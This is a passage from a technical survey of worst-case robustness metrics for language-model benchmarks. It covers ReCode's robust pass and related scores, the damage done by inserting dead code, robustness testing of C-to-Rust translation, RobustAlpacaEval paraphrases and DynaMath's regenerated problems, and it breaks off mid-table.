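When k > 1, a task gets full credit if at least one of its k rounds passes, even if most fail. The first row of the table shows the effect for a model that solves each variant of a task independently with probability 0.8. With s = 5, a single round passes with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, and at least one of k rounds passes with probability 1 − (1 − 0.33)ᵏ.

| Condition for success with five variants | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
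|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one round passes on all variants (robust pass) | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Each variant passes in at least one round | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With four rounds, the score is back to 0.80, the model's success rate on a single attempt at a single variant. With ten rounds, the penalty for having five variants almost disappears.

This happens only when the failures are random. Another model might always solve four of the variants and never solve the fifth. Its average is also 0.8, but its robust pass is zero for every k, because no round can pass. A model that always solves four variants but fails the fifth 90% of the time scores 0.10 at k = 1, but still reaches 0.65 at k = 10.

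Wang and colleagues tested larger values of k with 100 sampled programs per prompt and one version per transformation. Both pass@k and robust pass rose with k, but the relative gap between them stayed about the same. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps a model close to its most probable answer, so a prompt that failed once probably failed again in most rounds of sampling.

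Robust pass also does not clearly describe any programmer's experience when k is above 1. A programmer who can make k attempts makes them all with one wording and needs one of them to work. The second row of the table measures whether this would succeed for every wording, and at k = 2 it is 0.82, compared with 0.55 for robust pass. Robust pass is lower because it requires the successes for all five wordings to fall in the same round, which doesn't matter to a programmer. The two measures are equal at k = 1, which is the easiest value to interpret.

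### Robust Drop and Robust Relative

ReCode has two further metrics. *Robust Drop* is the relative loss from the original prompts:

RobustDrop_s@k = (pass@k − RobustPass_s@k) / pass@k

If a model solves 50 tasks with the original prompts and 21 on every variant, its Robust Drop is 29/50, or 58%. The value can be negative because the set of variants does not include the original prompt. For example, CodeGen-2B-mono solved 38 HumanEval tasks with the original docstrings and 41 with the docstrings changed to the past tense, which is a Robust Drop of −7.9%.

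*Robust Relative* counts changes in both directions, including those that cancel out in the average. With one program per prompt, it is the share of tasks that the model either solves originally but fails on at least one variant, or fails originally but solves on at least one variant. When ReCode switched the naming style of the MBPP functions, for instance from snake case to camel case, CodeGen-16B-mono went from 396 solved tasks to 397. Robust Relative was 7.08%, or 69 tasks, because the model lost 34 tasks and gained 35. It solved only 362 tasks under both names.

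Robust Relative is less useful for ranking models, because a model that solves few tasks can lose only a few. Wang and colleagues compare nine models in four categories on two datasets. In all eight comparisons, the lowest, nominally best, value belongs to InCoder-1B or GPT-J, the two models with the lowest scores on the original prompts. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three metrics together.

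### Results for the models of 2021 and 2022

The nine models came from three families: CodeGen from Salesforce, InCoder from Meta and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. All date from 2021 or 2022, so their scores don't represent current models. The strongest was CodeGen-16B-mono, which has 16 billion parameters and had extra training on Python.

| CodeGen-16B-mono | Original prompts | Robust pass, s = 5, k = 1 | Robust Drop |
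|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, docstring | 0.305 | 0.128 | 58% |
| HumanEval, function name | 0.305 | 0.213 | 30% |
| HumanEval, syntax | 0.549 | 0.159 | 71% |
| HumanEval, format | 0.549 | 0.354 | 36% |
| MBPP, docstring | 0.407 | 0.163 | 60% |
| MBPP, function name | 0.407 | 0.279 | 31% |
| MBPP, syntax | 0.571 | 0.038 | 93% |
| MBPP, format | 0.571 | 0.403 | 29% |

The original scores for syntax and format are higher because their prompts already contain half the solution. Robust Drop therefore allows a fairer comparison with the other two categories than robust pass does, although finishing a function is a different task from writing a whole one.

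Larger CodeGen models generally had higher worst-case scores. For the Python-trained models, the average over all categories rose from about 0.17 at 2 billion parameters to about 0.22 at 16 billion. The gain was much smaller for HumanEval docstrings. The larger model solved 50 of the original prompts and the smaller one solved 38, but the larger model solved only 21 tasks on every variant, compared with 20 for the smaller one. With 164 tasks, scores this low have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so a one-task gap is not evidence that either model is better by this measure.

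The variants also turned some failures into successes. For CodeGen-16B-mono and HumanEval docstrings, Robust Relative was 35.4%, or 58 tasks. Based on the other counts, the model failed between 15 and 29 of these with the original docstring but solved them with at least one altered version. An ordinary benchmark score can't show that these failures depended on the wording.

Zhang and colleagues give results for two models from 2023, with the two datasets pooled. StarCoder solved 41.3% of the original prompts and CodeGen-16B-mono solved 39.2%, but under docstring changes StarCoder scored 11.6% and CodeGen 15.8%. Under syntax changes, StarCoder fell from 59.3% to 4.2%, and WizardCoder, a version of StarCoder with further training, fell from 61.1% to 9.9%. Robustness may not fully explain why StarCoder fell below CodeGen. The CodeGen figures match the original ReCode results, which involve no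 random sampling, but Zhang and colleagues sampled five programs per prompt in their main experiments. If they did the same for StarCoder, chance failures would have lowered its worst-case score.

### What greedy decoding removes

Wang and colleagues used *greedy decoding* for their main results, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The same prompt then always produces the same program, so if the model passes one variant and fails another, the change in the prompt caused the difference.

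The failing variant is not necessarily harder. When two continuations are almost equally probable, nearly any edit can change which one is more probable, and greedy decoding then produces a completely different program. The 34 losses and 35 gains from the change of naming style look like this effect. If camel case were harder for the model, there should have been more losses than gains.

ReCode's data also suggest how much random sampling lowers a worst-case score. In a separate experiment on HumanEval, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 programs per prompt from CodeGen-16B-mono, using one version of each transformation. The average score on the original prompts was 0.306, close to the greedy score of 0.305. But robust pass for function names was 0.183, below the greedy score of 0.213, even though the sampled test had only 6 versions per task and the greedy test had 26. This is probably because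 sampling adds chance failures. Chance successes offset most of their effect on the average, but a single failure loses the task under the all-variants rule. Greedy and sampled worst-case scores are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and prompts. The greedy score also measures the model at a setting its users may not choose.

### Why five versions

Wang and colleagues measured Robust Drop and Robust Relative for CodeGen-16B-mono at every s from 1 to 10. Both rose with s and began to level off, as expected for worst-case scores. The rise was larger for docstrings and syntax, where the random transformations have more possible results. The format scores could change little because only one of the six format transformations is random. Going from s = 5 to s = 10 raises the number of format versions only from 10 to 15, but the number of docstring versions from 38 to 73.

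ReCode recommends s = 5 as a balance between the strength of the test and the computation it requires, which grows roughly in proportion to s. A full test on both datasets requires generating about 114,000 programs per model at s = 5 and about 216,000 at s = 10. The reason for choosing five is practical, as the curves show no natural stopping point there. Zhang and colleagues chose s = 10 to make differences between their training methods easier to see.

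Even at s = 1, the category scores are strict because the model must pass every transformation in the category. In the sampling experiment, using one version of each of the ten docstring transformations lowered CodeGen-16B-mono's score from 0.306 to 0.143. With greedy decoding and all 38 versions, the score was 0.128. The decoding differs, so the comparison is rough, but most of the loss seems to come from requiring ten kinds of change at once, and little from adding more versions. The value s = 5 alone is therefore a poor guide to how many prompts a model had to pass.

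### Are models most sensitive to syntax?

Wang and colleagues report as a main finding that code generation models are most sensitive to syntax changes. The category scores seem to support this, since syntax has the largest Robust Drop for CodeGen-16B-mono on both datasets. But a model passes a task in a category only if it passes every version of every transformation in that category, and some categories have more versions than others. A category's score therefore depends on the number of versions as well as the kind of change.

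The number of versions alone could produce large differences in scores. A model that failed 5% of all versions at random, whatever the transformation, would score 0.60 on format with 10 versions, 0.26 on syntax or function names with 26, and 0.14 on docstrings with 38. Real failures cluster on the same tasks, so the true effect must be smaller, but part of the models' apparent robustness to format changes probably comes from the small number of versions. The number of versions can't explain why models appear less robust to syntax changes than to docstring changes, though, because syntax has fewer versions.

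A fairer comparison uses scores for individual transformations at the same s, which Wang and colleagues report in an appendix. The table gives the Robust Drop of CodeGen-16B-mono for the random transformations, each with five versions.

| Transformations with s = 5 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring (7 transformations) | 12% to 42% | 2% to 43% |
| Function name (5) | 0% to 16% | −1% to 6% |
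| Syntax: dead code | 71% | 90% |
| Syntax: all others (4) | 2% to 14% | 5% to 25% |
| Format: random blank lines | 17% | 18% |

Inserting dead code is by far the most damaging transformation, but the other syntax transformations are fairly mild. The most damaging of these replaces a variable's name with a random string. Six of the seven docstring transformations do more damage than this on HumanEval, and five do on MBPP. For example, swapping the sides of a comparison lowers the score on HumanEval by 7%, while putting random letters of the docstring in upper case lowers it by 42%.

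Dead code also accounts for nearly all of the drop in the syntax category. On HumanEval, CodeGen-16B-mono completed 90 of the unchanged half-solutions, but only 26 in all five versions with dead code. Its score for the whole syntax category is also 26, so the other five transformations removed no further tasks. The same is true of five other models out of the nine. On MBPP, dead code alone reduced the number of tasks CodeGen-16B-mono completed from 556 to 54, and the other transformations removed only 17 more.

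The function-name category on MBPP shows the opposite pattern. No single transformation there lowers the score by more than 6%, but the category as a whole lowers it by 31%, because different changes cause failures on different tasks. The category score therefore doesn't show whether a large drop comes from one very harmful transformation or several mild ones.

A second comparison uses the transformations with no random element, which produce one version each. On HumanEval, back-translating the docstring lowers CodeGen-16B-mono's score by 20%, turning the docstring into comments lowers it by 17%, and renaming a variable to `VAR_0` lowers it by 10%. On MBPP, the drops are 5%, 7% and 10%, respectively. Neither docstring changes nor syntax changes consistently cause the larger drop.

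With random variable names, the two InCoder models lose 53% and 55% on HumanEval and 42% and 48% on MBPP, so their weakness on syntax goes beyond dead code. For CodeGen-16B-mono, however, "most sensitive to dead code" would be a better description of the result.

### Why dead code does so much damage

Wang and colleagues interpret the syntax scores as a sign that the models understand syntax poorly, but their analysis of failures suggests a narrower problem. They found that dead code does the most harm directly before the point where the model has to continue. In one HumanEval task, the function converts a number to another base, and the half-solution stops just inside a loop. ReCode inserted a second loop there that never runs and contains the line `return ret`. CodeGen-16B-mono then wrote only an empty line. Wang and colleagues suggest that the inserted return statement misled it, perhaps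 because functions often end with one.

Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case from MBPP, with a 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model. The function has to check whether all the numbers in a list are different. The half-solution ends with the condition that they are, so the next line should be `return True`. ReCode inserted a block that returns True under a condition that never holds, and the model continued with `return False`. It had apparently treated the inserted block as handling the case where the numbers are all different, and moved on to the case where they are not.

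The importance of position also helps explain how the damage grows with s. Suppose a half-solution has three places where the block could go, all equally likely, and only the last is harmful. One version has a 33% chance of putting the block there, but the chance that at least one of five does is 87%. With ten possible places, the figures are 10% and 41%. Five versions are therefore more likely to include the harmful position when the program is short. This may contribute to the very low scores on MBPP, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the dataset's more varied coding style.

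The ranking of the categories seems to depend on s. In the sampling experiment on HumanEval, with one version of each transformation (s = 1), the Robust Drop of CodeGen-16B-mono was 55% for syntax and 53% for docstrings. With five versions (s = 5) and greedy decoding, it was 71% and 58%. The gap between syntax and docstrings was therefore 13 points instead of 2, although this comparison is also imperfect because the decoding method changed.

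The strongest evidence that one transformation drives the result comes from Zhang and colleagues' attempt to improve it through training. They used ReCode's transformations to alter a quarter of the examples in a training set of real programs and continued training CodeGen-6B on it, while making sure that the model did not learn to produce typing errors and dead code itself. For comparison, they trained the same model on the unaltered programs. The table gives results on both datasets combined, at s = 10.

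| CodeGen-6B after further training | Ordinary programs | Programs with transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Robust pass, dead code only | 3.3% | 41.2% |
| Robust pass, random variable names only | 37.1% | 36.0% |
| Robust pass, all syntax changes | 2.6% | 27.7% |
| Robust Drop, syntax | 95% | 48% |
| Robust Drop, docstring | 50% | 39% |
| Robust Drop, function name | 45% | 41% |
| Robust Drop, format | 35% | 16% |

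The score for dead code rose by 38 points, while the scores for the other syntax transformations that ReCode originally tested changed by little more than a point. This raised the score for the whole category more than tenfold. Syntax still had the largest Robust Drop after training, but the gap between it and the next category shrank from 46 points to 7.

Very little of this improvement depended on the special training methods that Zhang and colleagues developed. Replacing a quarter of the examples with altered ones gave a syntax score of 27.66%, against 27.70% for the full method. The original weakness probably came largely from unfamiliarity, since programmers seldom leave a loop that runs zero times in the middle of a function. The result shows that a model can learn to ignore dead code of this type. Because the training and the test used the same kinds of transformation, the experiment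 does not show whether the model would also cope better with kinds it had never seen.

A comparison at equal s also does not control for the strength of each change. Wang and colleagues set the probability of a typing error at 5% per character and the probability of a change to upper case at 35%. Doubling either probability would make the docstring category look worse without any change in the models. Any ranking of categories depends on such settings, and a claim that models are more sensitive to one kind of change than another applies only to the strengths tested.

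The size and causes of the losses are probably different for more recent models. *TREAT* (2025) tested models on code that had been reworded or restructured without changing its behavior. Average scores fell by no more than about 3% for reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by more than 20% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which answered without a reasoning step. Adding misleading comments lowered scores the most. These are average losses, so they can't be compared with ReCode's worst-case figures.

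## Robust pass in several programming languages and in C-to-Rust translation

ReCode tests only Python, and the same transformation can be a mild change in one language and a strong one in another. Camel case is unusual for Python function names but standard for Java methods. Indentation determines the structure of a Python program but affects only the layout of Java or C code. A model's robustness in Python is therefore a weak guide to its robustness in other languages.

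A multi-language follow-up from 2025 uses ReCode's metric. The model gets five altered prompts per task and writes one program for each, so s = 5, k = 1 and the result is a plain worst-case score. ReCode also uses five prompts, based on the curves of a single model on Python problems. In another language, those curves might level off at fewer or more prompts.

### Counting a task when t of s variants pass

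The follow-up also has a partial-case score, the share of tasks for which at least t of the s variants pass. This is the worst-case score when t = s, and the share of tasks that the model solves under at least one wording when t = 1.

In the five-task example from the first section, with four variants per task, the partial-case score is 80% at t = 1 and t = 2, 60% at t = 3 and 40% at t = 4. From t − 1 to t, the score falls by the share of tasks that pass exactly t − 1 variants. Task D passes two variants, so it stops counting at t = 3, and task C passes three, so it stops counting at t = 4.

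The mean of the scores from t = 1 to t = s always equals the average score, here 65%, because a task with c passes earns credit at exactly c of the s thresholds. So if two models have the same average score, the one with the higher worst-case score must score lower at some more lenient threshold. The table shows this for the four models in the section on the number of variants that average 80%, now with five variants per task.

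| How success rates vary over tasks | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8 on every task | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| q = 1 on 80% of tasks, q = 0 on the rest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At t = 5 the first three models' scores range from 0.33 to 0.61, but at t = 4 they are within two points of each other. Allowing one failure in five removes most of the information about consistency that the strict rule provides. At t = 3 the order reverses, and the model that fails at random on every task comes first. If a paper reports only one value of t, that choice can therefore determine which model looks most robust. Reporting every value avoids this and requires no further runs.

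If one of the five variants is faulty and can't be solved, every model gets a worst-case score of zero on that task, while the score at t = 4, which allows one failure, still depends on the model. But allowing one failure also hides a real weakness on one kind of wording.

A partial rule also keeps the score interpretable as the number of variants grows. If t is a fixed proportion of s, say three quarters, the score approaches the share of tasks on which the model's success rate is above 75%. If every variant must pass, the score keeps falling toward the share of tasks on which the model never fails. With few variants, rounding can make a partial rule stricter. An 80% requirement means four passes out of five, but with four variants it means all four.

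### A translator that checks its own output

A December 2025 study of C-to-Rust translation departs further from the metric's original use by altering a program instead of a prompt. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that C allows, so companies with old C code have a reason to convert it. The study's system prompts a language model to translate a C file into Rust and then runs a series of checks. The Rust code must compile and pass a linter, a tool that flags suspicious code. The last check is *differential fuzzing*, which runs the C and Rust programs on many generated inputs and looks for differences in behavior. If a check fails, the system sends the result back to the model for repair, with at most five attempts per run.

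The benchmark has 50 C files, some public and some internal to a company, chosen to represent embedded software. The researchers ran the system 20 times on each file, mainly with GPT-4o mini. The table gives pass@5, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, for different limits on the number of attempts within a run.

| Most attempts allowed in one run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
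| Rust code compiles | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fuzzing also finds no difference | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the first repair. After that, the code almost always compiled, but about a fifth of the files still failed. File size explains much of this. Files of up to 500 tokens almost always succeeded, those of 500 to 1,000 tokens sometimes did, and larger ones mostly failed.

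The robustness test uses 51 ways of altering the C files. Thirty come from earlier work, including ReCode, and the other 21 are new, added so that no single kind of change would dominate.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Comments and indentation | translate the comments into German and back; remove them |
| Identifiers | replace names with `a`, `b`, `c` |
| Declarations | insert constants or dead code |
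| Functions | move a block of code into a new function; change a function's signature |
| Equivalent statements | switch `for` and `while` loops |
| Decision logic | duplicate a condition; rewrite it by De Morgan's law |

Most changes left GPT-4o mini's pass@5 close to its value on the original files. The clear exception was having a language model move blocks of code into new functions, perhaps because this makes the control flow more complex.

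Dead code was very damaging in ReCode but not unusually so here. GPT-4o mini is a much better model than CodeGen, but the task is also different. A translator has the complete program and only has to preserve its behavior, whereas ReCode's models had to continue an unfinished one.

### A different calculation under the same name

The study calls its worst-case result robust pass@k but calculates it differently from ReCode. It draws a set of 20 versions of the files, including the unchanged one, takes the lowest pass@5 among the versions, and repeats this for 10,000 random sets. ReCode's method would instead group the runs into rounds and check whether any round succeeds on all 20 versions.

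At k = 5 the two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a translator succeeds on each of 20 versions of a file in 80% of runs, independently. The chance that a round succeeds on all 20 versions is about 1%, and the chance that at least one of five rounds does is about 6%. But every version's pass@5, including the lowest, is above 99.9%. The minimum is closer to what a developer experiences, since a developer has one version of the file and can run the translator on it five times. However, it describes only the least favorable version, not the chance that all 20 would succeed.

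With few runs, the lowest of 20 estimates also tends to be too low. If a file succeeds in 30% of runs in every version, its true pass@5 is 83%. If each estimate came from only five runs, at least one of the 20 versions would fail all five about 97% of the time, and the minimum would be zero.

The researchers found a wide gap between the lowest and highest results in their sets, with the average close to the result for unchanged files. They argue that the lowest result is the right measure when nobody can check the output. Their system can check its output by fuzzing, so it could take advantage of the gap by translating several versions of a file and keeping a translation that passes. This depends on how thorough the fuzzing is, because fuzzing can miss a difference in behavior.

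They report that using varied versions improved pass@5 by up to 9% over the unchanged files. Some of this gain probably comes from extra attempts. Taking the best of 20 versions, with five runs each, uses up to 100 runs, while pass@5 on the unchanged file uses five. The number of unchanged files GPT-4o mini solved was still rising after 20 runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 44 of the 50 unchanged files in 20 runs. A fair test of variety would compare equal numbers of runs on altered and unchanged files.

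### Whether feedback narrows the gap

In principle, feedback should help a worst-case score more than an average one. The model in the previous section solves each of five variants with probability 0.8. One independent retry after each failure raises its worst-case score from 33% to 82%, but its average score only from 80% to 96%. Retries don't help with a variant that the model can never solve.

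Feedback had little measured effect on the average because, without it, the altered files' average pass@5 was only about 0.01 below that of the unchanged files. With feedback and up to five attempts, the difference disappeared. The gap between the lowest and highest results remained wide with feedback, so the choice of version still mattered.

Feedback had a clearer effect on the gap between models. In single runs without it, GPT-4o mini succeeded about 50% more often than Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. With feedback, the lead shrank to 13%. Scores from such a system therefore depend on both the model and the checks, so a developer who removed the checks could not expect the same robustness.

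The checks can also cause failures. Some alterations made it hard to connect the program to the fuzzer, and in several runs an altered file triggered the model provider's content filter, which rejected the request. Across all causes, such errors affected about 2.5% of results for unchanged files and 3% to 4% for altered ones. These rates barely change an average, but in a worst-case score over 20 single runs, an error rate of 3.3% would make about half of all files fail if the errors fell at random. In practice the errors cluster, and two files accounted for most of those on unchanged code. A worst-case score should still separate a wrong translation from a broken test.

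### Prompts and programs as variants

Prompts are usually somewhat ambiguous, so if a reworded docstring leads to a different program, the model may have misread it or the new wording may permit another reading. A C program is much less ambiguous because its code determines the behavior that the translation must preserve. Changing names and comments removes hints without changing the specification. A failure on a correctly altered program is therefore easier to attribute to the translator, provided that the test harness can handle the alteration.

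Neither study has a strong justification for its number of variants. The multi-language study uses five, the same number as ReCode. The C-to-Rust study uses sets of 20, which matches its number of runs on unchanged files. Its 10,000 draws keep the result from depending on which 20 versions happen to be picked, but they don't show that 20 is enough. The one clearly harmful alteration is missing from about 60% of these sets, so larger sets would include it more often and would probably give a lower minimum.

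### Robust pass on newer models

Papers from 2025 and 2026 report robust pass on newer models than ReCode's, though mostly on small ones. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses robust pass to compare ways of feeding text into a model. Most language models read text that a separate program, called a tokenizer, has split into tokens. A byte-level model reads the raw bytes instead, which takes more computation for the same amount of text. Zheng and colleagues also trained "proxy" models mostly on text compressed by either a tokenizer or a small neural network, but these models read raw bytes in use. All four models in the table have 7 billion parameters.

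| Model | HumanEval, original prompts | Robust pass, five variants, average of ReCode's four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 32.9% | 14.9% |
| Byte-level | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| Proxy, with tokenizer | 32.9% | 19.1% |
| Proxy, with neural compressor | 30.5% | 19.8% |

The first and third models solve the same share of the original prompts but differ by four points on robust pass. The byte-level model solves 11 fewer original prompts than the tokenizer model but has a higher robust pass. Format changes contribute most to the gap. An extra space can change how a tokenizer divides the text around it, while it adds one character to a byte-level model's input. Syntax changes cause large losses in all four models. The two proxy models differ by about one task per category, which is too small a difference to rank them.

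These models are recent, but they are research models with limited training. They all score lower than CodeGen-16B-mono, which averages 21.4% over the four categories in ReCode's own HumanEval results. The recent models' results show that the input format affects robustness, but not how much code models have improved since 2022.

In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) applied robust pass to Meta's Llama 3 and CodeLlama as well as to ReCode's original models. They grouped the changes by whether they altered characters, words or sentences. Word changes generally did more damage than sentence changes, and the results for character changes were mixed. Llama 3, a general model, was more robust than CodeLlama in some tests, although CodeLlama had special training on code.

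Results like these depend heavily on which changes the researchers include. In *EvaLooop* (2025), DeepSeek-Coder-7B fell from 64.6% to 1.1% when the prompt's structure changed, but wordier prompts did not hurt it much. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was robust to the new structure but fell from 76.2% to 54.5% on the wordier prompts. If a benchmark included only one of these changes, that choice would determine which model looked robust and which looked fragile. A worst-case score over both changes can be at most 1.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-7B and 54.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

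Readers comparing papers also have to check how each metric is calculated. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports "relative degradation", which resembles ReCode's Robust Drop but uses the ordinary score on altered prompts instead of the worst-case score. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) uses the name Robust Drop for an absolute difference in ordinary accuracy. In the five-task example, with variant 1 as the original, relative degradation is 25%, the absolute drop is 20 points and ReCode's Robust Drop is 50%.

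The second of these papers also has an all-or-nothing measure, "program-level strict robustness", which is the share of programs for which a model correctly predicts the output on every input tested. A new input usually changes the correct output, so these input variants are closer to template variants than to ReCode's equivalent ones.

For stronger models, average losses can be used to bound the worst-case score. *TREAT* reports separate losses for four kinds of change to code. DeepSeek-R1 starts at 98.1% and loses between 1.5% and 5.9% of that score, depending on the kind of change. If each task has one version of each kind, the model's worst-case score over the four must be between about 81% and 92%. Claude Sonnet 4 starts at 94.7% and loses up to 8.6%, which puts its worst-case score between about 54% and 87%. GPT-4o starts at 73.1% and loses up to 28.3%, so its worst-case score is at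 most about 52% and could be far lower.

The bounds on the worst-case score are much looser with more versions. An average of 99% over ReCode's 38 docstring versions is consistent with any worst-case score from 62% to 99%.

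## Reworded queries, regenerated maths problems and altered instructions

Three benchmarks directly measure how a worst-case score changes with the number and kind of variants. RobustAlpacaEval rewords ordinary requests to a chatbot, DynaMath regenerates maths problems with new numbers and pictures, and IFEval++ alters instructions about the form of an answer. None involves programs or agents, so their scores don't show how well a model writes code or carries out a job. But each has ten or eleven variants per task, and together they cover both equivalent and template variants.

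### A graded worst score

RobustAlpacaEval, from Cao and colleagues' 2024 study of worst-prompt performance, contains each query in its original wording and ten paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and people checked and corrected them for meaning and fluency. A reply to a query such as "write a character sketch" can't be tested for correctness, so GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the reply beats GPT-4 Turbo's own. A query's worst score is the lowest of its eleven win probabilities, and the benchmark's score is the mean of these worst scores.

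This is a graded score, but the algebra of pass-or-fail scores still applies. Suppose a query has win probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 under two wordings. Both wordings pass if the pass mark is 0.2, but only the first passes if it is 0.5. Both pass for 30% of the pass marks between 0 and 1, which equals the lower win probability, 0.3. A graded worst-case score is therefore the average of the pass-or-fail worst-case scores over all pass marks, so it must fall in the same way as wordings are added.

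Cao and colleagues calculated the curve for Llama-2-70B-chat by averaging over every possible choice of wordings.

| Number of wordings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worst score | 29.18 | 21.01 | 17.48 | 15.40 | 13.95 | 11.19 | 9.93 | 9.38 |
| Average best score | 29.18 | 37.34 | 41.97 | 45.17 | 47.55 | 52.18 | 54.11 | 54.86 |

The second wording lowers the worst score by about 8 points and the eleventh by about half a point, but each doubling of the number of wordings cuts the score by a similar proportion. The cut is between 27% and 29% whether the number goes from one to two, two to four, four to eight or five to ten. Cao and colleagues conclude that the curve levels off and that ten paraphrases are enough, but if the proportional decline continued, 22 wordings would give a score of about 6.7. The figure of 9.38 is therefore the worst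 score for eleven wordings, and more wordings could lower it further.

The models also rank differently by worst score than by average score. The seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and six small or medium-sized open models. Gemma-1.1-7B had the highest average, 31.04, but Llama-2-70B-chat had the highest worst score. Mistral-7B averaged 21.82 and the much smaller Gemma-1.1-2B averaged 15.27, but Mistral-7B's worst score was slightly lower, at 4.22 against 4.42. Most of the worst scores are so close together that they hardly distinguish the models.

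### Different models, different worst wordings

The wordings that hurt one model seldom hurt the others. Cao and colleagues also compared the full rankings of the eleven wordings across models using Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.238 for all seven models, 0.443 for the three Llama models and 0.548 for the two Gemma models. They conclude that agreement is higher within a model family, but only moderate.

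Even that probably overstates the agreement, because unrelated rankings from k models have an expected W of 1/k, not zero. That is 0.14 for seven models, 0.33 for three and 0.50 for two. Converted to the average correlation between pairs of rankings, W is about 0.11 for all the models, 0.16 for the Llama family and 0.10 for the Gemma family. Two models from the same family agree hardly more than two from different companies.

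Such low correlations could mean that each model has its own stable weaknesses, or that the rankings are mostly noise, since each wording is ranked on a single reply that was judged once.

No subset of a fixed set of wordings is hard for every model. A designer therefore cannot fairly save computation by keeping only the wordings on which one model did badly, because the shortened set would be hard for that model and close to a random sample for every other one. The low agreement between models on which wordings are hard is also mild evidence that the paraphrases preserve the full request, since a paraphrase that left out part of it would probably lower every model's score.

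Cao and colleagues also could not identify the bad wordings in advance for a single model. *Perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, showed no consistent relation to performance. A classifier trained on the internal activations of Llama-2-7B-chat did little better than chance at picking the better of two wordings. When asked to choose between the best and worst wordings of a query, Llama-2-70B-chat picked the best 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

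One method did raise the worst score. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings, so every wording produces the same reply and the worst, average and best scores are equal. For Llama-2-70B-chat this shared score was 31.36, far above the old worst score and slightly above the old average, at several times the computation. For Llama-2-13B-chat, the worst score rose from 4.83 to 17.26, but the average fell from 23.97 to the same 17.26, so a typical user would have been worse off. If only the worst score were reported, both results would count as large improvements.

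### DynaMath's regenerated problems

DynaMath, also from 2024, tests models that take both images and text. It has 501 seed questions, each written as a Python program that can generate new versions with a different picture or text. The benchmark uses ten versions of each, or 5,010 questions in all. These are template variants, since a new graph or number usually changes the correct answer.

GPT-4o averaged 63.7% and solved all ten variants of 34.7% of the seed questions. If each attempt had independently had a 63.7% chance of success, the worst-case score would have been about 1%. Outcomes are therefore strongly correlated within a question, with GPT-4o solving some questions in nearly any form and others in almost none. A Beta distribution that fits both scores has an intraclass correlation of about 0.56.

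That still leaves a gap of 29 points between the average and worst-case scores, some of which could be due to randomness between runs. DynaMath controls for this by measuring *repetition consistency*, which is how often a model gives the same answer when the same variant is repeated. For GPT-4o it was 94.1%.

Randomness alone cannot explain GPT-4o's measured worst-case score of 34.7%, so some questions must have variants that are harder for the model than others. If answers repeat 94.1% of the time, two runs of one variant can have different outcomes at most 5.9% of the time. If the ten variants of each question were equally hard, this randomness would lower the worst-case score to about 47% when spread evenly over the questions. Even if it were concentrated on the questions where it lowered the score most, the score could not go below about 42%.

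The second control identifies such questions individually. On 21.8% of the seed questions (about 109), GPT-4o could solve some variants but consistently failed others when they were repeated, so more attempts at those variants would not have helped.

Neither control shows why a model fails a particular variant. When the variants are equivalent, a repeatable failure on one wording is a fault in the model or in the rewording. With template variants, it can also mean that one version of the problem is harder than another, for example because it has awkward numbers or a graph that is hard to read. A student might get the same version wrong.

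### The ratio of worst-case to average score

DynaMath also divides the worst-case score by the average score. The ratio is 1 if a model solves every variant of each question it can solve at all, and 0 if it never solves a complete set. For GPT-4o it is 34.7/63.7, or 0.54. The ratio resembles one minus ReCode's Robust Drop, except that ReCode divides by the score on the original prompts. Dividing by the average suits template variants better, because none of the ten versions is the original.

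The ratio only partly achieves its purpose of separating robustness from ability. If GPT-4o's average rose to 90% while the intraclass correlation, which measures how strongly outcomes cluster within questions, stayed at 0.56, the ratio would still rise from 0.54 to 0.85. We should therefore expect stronger models to have higher ratios, and the ratio is most informative for models with similar averages.

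### Newer models on regenerated problems

Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, has published DynaMath scores for models newer than GPT-4o. The comparison table released with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B lists 86.8 for GPT-5.2, 86.3 for Qwen's own model, 85.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and 79.7 for Claude Opus 4.5. The row is labelled only with the benchmark's name, so it is unclear whether these are averages or worst-case scores. If GPT-5.2's 86.8% is an average, its expected worst-case score over ten randomly generated variants could be anywhere from about 24% to 86.8%.

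*Sci-Rho* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for 17 newer models on a test of the same design. It has 606 templates from secondary-school mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, each with ten variants. Every problem requires its picture to solve. The variants change numbers, shapes, colors, the arrangement of objects or the type of function in a graph. In mathematics, the part closest to DynaMath, GPT-5.4 averaged 90.3% and solved all ten variants of 72.4% of the templates. The table gives scores on the English version for all five subjects combined, weighted by each subject's number of templates.

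| Model | Average score | Worst-case score | Ratio |
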